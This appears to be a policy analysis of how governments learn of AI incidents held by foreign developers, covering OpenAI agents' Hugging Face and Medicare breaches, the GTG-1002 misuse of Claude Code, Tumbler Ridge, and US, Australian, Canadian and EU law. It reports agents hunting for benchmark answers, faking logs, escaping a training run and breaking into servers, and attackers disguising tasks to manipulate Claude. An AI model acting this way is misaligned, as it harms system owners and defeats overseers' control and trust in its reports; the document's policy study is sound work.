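The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of internal testing going wrong. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures the ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe that an agent inferred that the platform might hold the benchmark's solutions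 and went looking for them instead of solving the task.

Hugging Face's investigators used the company's own records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, identify two flaws that let the agents in, and conclude that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. But the investigators could not see what had happened inside OpenAI. About 1,200 agents there had found a shared message board and 700 of them had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which described a report by the research organisation METR. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, so an inspector who obtained those logs would have had to check them against other records before relying on them.

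OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it is weak on the company's own conduct.

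Mission Local also cites a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. The German police could have examined the site in May, but they would have had no obvious reason to suspect an experiment in an American laboratory.

Incidents can also occur during training. A lawsuit by California, as described by IBTimes UK, alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. Nobody outside the company could have learned from an ordinary exchange with a chatbot that a training run had gone wrong.

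Public counts of incidents mostly miss events like these, because somebody has to notice an incident, connect it to AI and make it public before it can be documented. Stanford HAI reports 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

### Attackers in a third country

People can also misuse a released model to attack a country where neither they nor the developer is located. In November 2025, the American developer Anthropic reported a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

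The attackers broke the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude that it was running a legitimate test for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

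A victim's logs could show an intruder mapping the network and trying stolen passwords, as in many ordinary attacks, but not the attackers' instructions to Claude or the names of the other targets. Anthropic could see both because the attackers worked through its servers. The victim's government could ask China for the attackers' computers, but it would hardly expect an answer if the Chinese state had sponsored the attack. So it would need Anthropic's logs, which were under American jurisdiction.

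The logs also needed checking, because Claude's output sometimes listed passwords as obtained when they did not work, or labelled public information as a secret discovery. Investigators would have to compare that output with the victims' systems to find out what Claude had taken.

Anthropic did not name the targets or publish the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations could have searched for in their own records. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting victims, but outsiders could not verify its claims about who was behind the attack and how much of the work Claude did. A government that heard nothing from Anthropic or a victim could not find out whether the attackers had targeted anyone in its country.

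### Models that anyone can download

If GTG-1002 had run a model with openly released weights on its own computers, the developer would have had no accounts to ban and no logs to hand over. Officials anywhere can download such a model and test it, but no company can give them a list of its users. A platform can count downloads, though people may pass on copies. If someone runs the model on rented servers, the cloud company knows who pays for them but may not know what the model is doing. Users can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards, so officials who test the original may learn little about the copy an attacker used. Investigators have to rely on evidence from the victim's system and, if they find it, the attacker's computer.

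The Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, are preparing a scheme under which models would receive more scrutiny before release. Lizzi C. Lee, who studies the Chinese economy, and Simon Hedlin, who studies policy on open models, describe it in an autumn 2026 article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Developers could fully release models in a green group, but would release those in a yellow group in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and hold back those in a red group until a review was complete. This could produce useful evidence before the weights spread, but it would not make later users easier to trace.

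### What the American government can require

When a developer is based in the United States, the US government may also lack the evidence that an affected state is missing. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

Under a 2023 executive order, the US Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports on training, security and safety tests. It had begun doing so by 29 January 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. This use of the law was unusual because officials had mostly used that power for one-off surveys of an industry, and now they wanted reports indefinitely. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

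President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement. It encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models and expressly rules out a mandatory licence, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The government can receive a model up to 30 days before wider release, the Washington Examiner reports in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

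A review thirty days before release comes late if the company has already used the model internally for months. A model that the company never intends to release may never be reviewed. According to OpenAI, the breach of Hugging Face mainly involved an internal research model with reduced safeguards, so a pre-release review could easily have missed that model.

In September 2026, leading developers also signed a White House accord promising to find and fix safety problems. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord does not require developers to notify a regulator and sets no deadline for reports. A White House task force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The United States has the most frontier developers, but the main federal body that tests AI models has a budget of only $15 million a year. Its counterpart in Britain, which had one notable model in last year's count,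 has almost $90 million.

### Reporting duties in three states

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or have started to. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from internal use, and send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

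All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 had a stricter reporting threshold than California's law because it covered incidents with only a potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press. Later amendments brought New York's text closer to California's, so the shorter deadline is now a more dependable difference between the two laws than the reporting threshold.

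Illinois has adopted its own frontier safety law, Senate Bill 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists it with the California and New York laws as one that a pending federal bill would replace.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so California had jurisdiction over the company, its staff and its records. The state also had a law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office later said that the legislature had not intended SB 53 to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

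The definition in the law explains most of this. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
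- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is harder to dismiss, because the agents faked parts of their logs. The exception for tests helps OpenAI, since this happened during an evaluation, but one could argue that it does not apply because ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

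Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. They limited a duty to report hacking to cases where physical harm occurred, according to San Francisco Public Press. They also dropped mandatory independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, partly to meet opponents' objections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. He was running for Congress when he said this, but the earlier bill did include yearly outside audits.

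California learned more once its attorney general investigated. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly reported only 27. Not all of these cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

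If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the cases four months after the breach. The attorney general still lacked detailed information about dozens of them, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). A foreign government that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have known less than California, which needed an investigation to learn what it did.

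OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief recommends that governments extend reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, specify which records developers must keep, and require independent investigations of serious cases. A duty to report every failed escape could produce more reports than a small agency can handle, so legislators would need to decide which near misses developers must report. Under California's current definition, however, an agent can break into another company's systems for days without its developer having to report it.

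### Bills in Congress

Two federal bills would close part of this gap. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable incidents would include a model's attempt to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if no one was injured. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours and could share reports with American intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

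The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent reviews. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would apply to developers in every state, but as introduced it would also displace state laws on frontier safety, so its effect on monitoring would depend on whether its requirements were at least as broad as theirs.

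Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors, was rewriting it to widen incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but a Republican president could veto what they pass.

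### What Chinese authorities can demand

The Chinese government has broader powers over its developers. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must cooperate with inspections and, on request, explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. But the rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so, like the American pre-release review, they are weakest for internal use. Officials can also press Chinese companies for information in other ways. Lee and Hedlin report that the government has sent representatives into laboratories to discuss possible limits on the release of the most advanced models.

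Lee and Hedlin argue that the Chinese government's main difficulty is organisation. Several bodies share oversight of AI, including the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission, and China has no central authority for AI safety. Some agencies lack technical skills. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or read its internal logs.

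Foreign officials can see even less of this. Lee and Hedlin write from outside the government, and Chinese agencies may know more than they publish. If a foreign agency asks a Chinese developer for its logs, the Data Security Law may require the company to get official approval before answering.

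## Two harms whose evidence was held abroad, in Australia and Canada

In 2026, Australia and Canada learned that OpenAI had been holding information they would have wanted much earlier. In Australia, one of the company's agents had broken into a government website. In Canada, OpenAI had banned a user over conversations about violence, and about eight months later that user carried out a mass shooting. Neither country's law required the company to tell the authorities.

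### What the agent reached in Australia

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, then turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It did so between four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, still 18 June in the United States, so most accounts give the earlier date.

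The portal refused some of the agent's requests. OpenAI later told the Australian government by email that the agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It also retrieved statistics that were not public then but are now, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

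OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The Australian government has also said that no personal details appear to have been taken. The claim about credentials is less certain, because Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, a Romanian report on the apology OpenAI published in late September, lists them among the things the agent retrieved. If the report is right, OpenAI's first message to the government was wrong about a detail that is very important for securing a server.

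Accounts also differ about three other sites, which belonged to the Institute, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contact with them appeared entirely normal and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for unauthorised access to "Australian government websites", in the plural. Marles may be right that the agent obtained only public data from the three sites, but the failed attempt at the Institute was hardly normal use.

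### From the break-in to the announcement

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of test and training runs, a search it began after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. In early September, Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not mention it. OpenAI later said that Altman had not known about it at the time, although others in the company had.

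At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for public tip-offs about security flaws. Staff didn't notice the message until the following afternoon, then spent several days checking that the flaw was real. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September.

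The announcement came 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, then knew about it for another 29 days before emailing Australia. The remaining 14 days passed between the email and the announcement.

| Date in Australia | What the government knew | What it could compel, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nothing, although traces of the break-in may have been on its own server | The portal's records, from Services Australia |
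| 12 August | Still nothing | The same records; no law obliged OpenAI to report |
| 10–11 September | OpenAI's short description of the flaw, once staff opened the email | The portal's records; OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but could have withdrawn the offer |
| 15 September | That the flaw was real | With a criminal investigation, evidence from people and companies in Australia, and a request to the United States for the rest |
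| 24 September | OpenAI's account and the first results of its own inquiries | The same, plus testimony before parliament from anyone in Australia |

Australia does require businesses to report some cyber incidents. The Cyber Security Act 2024 created a duty to report ransomware, software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Appendix B status of Horizon 1 initiatives*. OpenAI's agent made no such demand, and both the company and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the authorities about a break-in by an agent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

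The most important evidence was OpenAI's record of the run: the instructions its staff gave, the steps the agent took, and any alarm that went off. Australia's server could show only what reached it. Australia's agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act would have been of little use, because it is designed for customers' data and this agent had no customer.

### Altman's refusal and the reach of a summons

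Several bodies looked into the incident, and reports often confuse them. The government set up a taskforce and commissioned a rapid review by its own agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security and electronic intelligence, assisted a forensic investigation of the affected systems. Separately, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties, took evidence in public. Parliament had created it in August to study AI in general, before anyone in the government knew about the breach.

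OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October after Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised, called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and said that the company would from now on notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information. The company was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other break-ins.

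Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it was trying to develop a standard for when to report. He said a law could provide one, and that the company would support mandatory disclosure. Anthropic's witnesses were also open to such a law. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said a long internal investigation had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites, and that Anthropic would have reported any within days. The committee could not check this because it had no more access to the records behind Orr's answer than it had to OpenAI's.

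The committee could not have forced Altman to attend while he stayed in the United States. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, and the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows either house to punish contempt with up to six months in prison or, for a company, a fine of up to $25,000. But nobody can enforce these powers in California, and mutual legal assistance would not help because it covers criminal cases, not parliamentary inquiries. A summons could affect Altman in practice only if he later travelled to Australia.

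Once Kwon had landed in Sydney, the committee could have ordered him to answer questions, as it could any OpenAI employee working in Australia, but he could only have told it what he happened to know. It could also have ordered him to produce the agent's logs, but OpenAI kept them on another continent. Even the maximum fine would be trivial for OpenAI. Commercial pressure on the company was stronger, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to buy computing power from large data centres in Australia that were still awaiting clearance.

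Parliament had more success getting documents from its own government. The emails that Information Age used became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them and the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled them on 23 November. They show in detail how slowly officials passed on the warning. Nobody has published comparable internal documents from OpenAI.

### Whether OpenAI broke Australian law

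Soon after the disclosure, Albanese said that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). By November it was clear that there would be no prosecution. Some reports went further, such as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary of press coverage compiled partly by AI, which states that the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law".

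Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, asked the Australian Federal Police at a committee hearing why there was no prosecution. In a written answer quoted by Information Age, the police said they had "not received a formal report of crime", had not begun an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. Because nobody had investigated, it remains open whether there was an offence. The government was the victim, so it could have made the report itself.

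Other accounts are more careful than HeadTopics. The Associated Press wrote that it was not clear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* relays an ABC report that the taskforce was supposed to examine the question and that government sources thought early on that a violation was unlikely. When journalists asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law, he did not answer directly.

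A prosecutor would have difficulty proving intent. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but the person must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, but OpenAI is, and a court can attribute intent to a company that authorised or tacitly permitted the conduct, or whose culture encouraged it. OpenAI says that it did not intend the break-in, and no public evidence contradicts this. But it has acknowledged noticing irregular activity by its agents as early as May. A prosecutor would want to know what staff had seen by 18 June and why they let an agent with reduced safeguards use the open internet.

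Answering that would require OpenAI's internal records. Without the company's consent, Australia would have needed American help to get them, and it could have requested that help only for a criminal investigation. The claim that OpenAI broke no law may be correct, but it currently rests on the early impressions of unnamed officials, and the only body that could have tested it never opened an investigation.

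Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke seems to see the intent requirement as the law's weak point. According to Information Age, he told reporters that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

### The rapid review and the planned regulator

On 10 November, the government published the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others, so Services Australia helped assess its own handling of the email. The government did not publish the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed that Australia's cyber security was very good, but nobody outside the government can verify this.

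Three of the recommendations bear directly on monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post that quotes the official text, gives them as follows:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, including of cyber incidents caused by agents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.
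- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers that make them.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law. One option is an offence of failure to prevent harm, for a company whose model does something harmful after the company failed to take reasonable precautions.

Under the third option, a prosecutor would have to prove only that the company's precautions were inadequate, without proving intent. The problem of evidence would remain, because the records of those precautions would be in the company's offices.

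Agreeing to consider something commits a government to little, but on the same day Albanese announced a firmer plan to legislate "Australian AI Standards" for frontier developers that want to operate in the country. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, quickly report incidents to the government, publish safety frameworks, and adapt to updated rules. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would assess models.

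The reference to every stage of development is the most useful part for a country in Australia's position. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was never on sale, so a law limited to released models would not have covered it. Whether the new law would cover such a case depends on definitions that nobody has written yet. The announcement did not specify which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as an incident, what "rapidly" means or how large the penalties would be. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether the June incident would have breached the planned rules.

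In September, an assistant minister said the government would introduce a bill before the end of the year. By November, the government planned to announce further details by year's end and introduce the bill in 2027. There was no bill by early December.

### The committee's 46 recommendations

The parliamentary committee had sent Albanese early advice in a letter on 12 October. The committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). All six duties announced in November reflect recommendations in that letter. The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed at the end of November with 46 recommendations. They have no legal force, and the government may reject any of them.

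Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the report, in which the committee calls for clear deadlines for reporting incidents, more money for the AI Safety Institute and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. Under its proposals, evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities, far more than a government gets by testing a finished model. An evaluator with that access might have seen the record of the Medicare run in June, or at least heard about it in August.

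But Australia cannot place an evaluator in a San Francisco office by its own authority. The committee therefore suggests that laboratories training offshore could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. An American or British institute would presumably do the detailed evaluation, and Australia would rely on it. This would spare Australia from sending inspectors abroad and companies from admitting a separate team from every country where they do business. But the Australian requirement would be only as strong as the foreign institute's access. American developers give federal testers early access to models voluntarily, and an institute that learns something in confidence may not be free to pass it on.

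The committee recommends that Australian agencies get early access to the models of companies that do train in Australia. The government is trying to attract such training, partly because it believes this would give the authorities more "access and influence". Local training would bring staff, computers and at least some records within reach of Australian orders. A disagreement over copyright is hindering this effort, because the companies see the current licensing arrangements as an obstacle to training there.

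The committee also wants to protect companies that report. Australia already has "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with certain information that victims of cyber incidents share with them. Under the committee's proposal, regulators could not use information from a developer's compulsory report of possible unauthorised activity to penalise that developer, but they could investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. The argument for this is that a company that fears a fine will describe an incident as vaguely as it can. But when the developer is foreign, its report may be the only good evidence the regulator ever receives, so a ban on using it could amount to immunity in practice.

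### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI said after the shooting that its automated tools and human reviewers had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse related to violence, and that it had banned the account. It had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force that also polices much of British Columbia. It decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, which was its threshold for contacting the police. OpenAI gave the police information about the account only after the attack.

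Before the shooting, Canada could not demand anything from OpenAI because no Canadian official knew that the account existed or that the company had banned it. Canadian law did not require OpenAI to report the conversations, and the police had no investigation in which to seek a warrant.

After the attack, Canada's legal position was much better than Australia's would be. The police were investigating murders, so they could ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the attacker's conversations and account details. In *Brecknell* (2018), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia had allowed such an order against Craigslist, an American website that did business in the province without a physical presence there. If OpenAI had refused, Canada could not have enforced the order in California, but it could have sent a request under its mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. Murder is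 a crime in both countries, and these requests usually concern a provider's records about a customer.

A murder investigation is much less suited to finding out how OpenAI makes its decisions. The Canadian government would want to know how many other Canadian accounts the company had banned for similar reasons, how many of those it had reported, and who set the threshold. A production order might not cover these questions, because they concern much more than one attacker's guilt, so the government had to raise them in meetings. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, called OpenAI representatives to Ottawa that month. The company promised to refer more cases and to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, but the government could not enforce those promises.

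Later in 2026, Canada signed a declaration led by France in which governments and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to share more information and build "early warning systems" for serious incidents. Global News reports that the declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said that anyone who wanted to know how well voluntary standards work could "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". His criticism is fair about enforcement, but even a binding declaration would probably not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, because the warnings are meant for "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and a person describing violence to a chatbot is neither.

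### Why a warning about a user is a different thing from a report about a model

A warning about a user concerns a person who may do harm, even if the model worked as its developer intended. The police need the warning before the harm happens, with the person's name, location and relevant conversations. A report about a model's behaviour concerns a system that may do the same thing again, for any user or for none. The Medicare agent was carrying out an ordinary research task for its own developer, and there was no suspicious customer to identify. The owners of the affected computers and the officials who monitor AI need such a report. It is useful even months late, because the same weakness may be present in other runs and later models.

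False alarms about users also do more harm than false alarms about models. If a developer reports every user who writes about violence, the police will visit novelists, teenagers in distress and people who were just angry, and some users will stop talking openly about their problems. That is a good reason for a fairly high threshold, although it does not show that OpenAI's threshold was right. A false alarm about a model mostly wastes the time of engineers and officials. Developers may fear embarrassment or the loss of trade secrets, but the report need not identify any private individual. A legislature can therefore set a much lower threshold for reports about models, and include near misses.

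One law is unlikely to address both harms well. Australia's planned duty to report misaligned behaviour would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, and lowering the threshold for calling the police would not have helped Services Australia learn of the security flaw in its server.

If a chatbot's safeguards fail and it helps a user plan an attack, the police need to know about the user and a safety agency needs to know about the failure. Both would start from the same conversation, which the police could probably obtain with a court order. The agency would also want the results of the developer's safety tests and details of any similar failures with other users, but most countries have no law that would let it request them.

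## Reaching foreign developers through access to the domestic market

A government can make disclosure a condition of selling in its country, even if it cannot search a company's offices abroad. A developer that refuses to answer the regulator's questions may then lose its customers there. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, inspects drug factories in India and China and can block imports from a factory that turns its inspectors away. Manufacturers let the inspectors in because they want to keep selling in the United States.

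The European Union has gone furthest in applying this idea to AI.

### What the AI Act requires of a foreign developer

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there in the course of business, even for free. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer in Country A, would come under the Act once it offered its model to a business in Lisbon, even if it had no office in Europe.

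Before that first offer, Article 54 would require Larkfield to appoint an authorised representative in the Union. The representative must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years and, on a reasoned request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of Larkfield, which avoids much of the trouble of serving papers abroad. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative does not have to hold training logs or records of what AI agents did, so those would stay with Larkfield.

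Providers have heavier duties if their model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Under Article 55, they must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

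The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a server and reads a few files may have caused none of these. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about cyber incidents. Signatories promise a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

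If the AI Office wants to know more, the Commission can use Article 91 to demand documents and other information needed to assess compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must include a purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. The detailed rules on access took effect on 10 August 2026 and appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

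Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that breach their duties, withhold information or deny access to a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. The Commission might struggle to collect from a company with no assets in Europe, as Ofcom did with 4chan, but it doesn't need a foreign court to restrict sales. Some people would still use a banned model, but few European banks or hospitals would buy one.

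### How the Commission has used its powers

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's first big case came just before its powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI reported a break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

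The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq. It asked providers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received some of the August requests.

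OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office had asked both companies on 6 November how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. She said that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

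The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission had "only sent requests for information", a spokesperson told Bloomberg, though several news outlets had described those requests as an investigation. By early December, the Commission had not announced a finding or a fine.

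The RubyGems incident shows how much the system depends on companies reporting themselves. In May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes that report as required, but Euractiv points out that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. OpenAI did file a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked. Outside researchers had discovered the hijacking, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed, according to The Next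 Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

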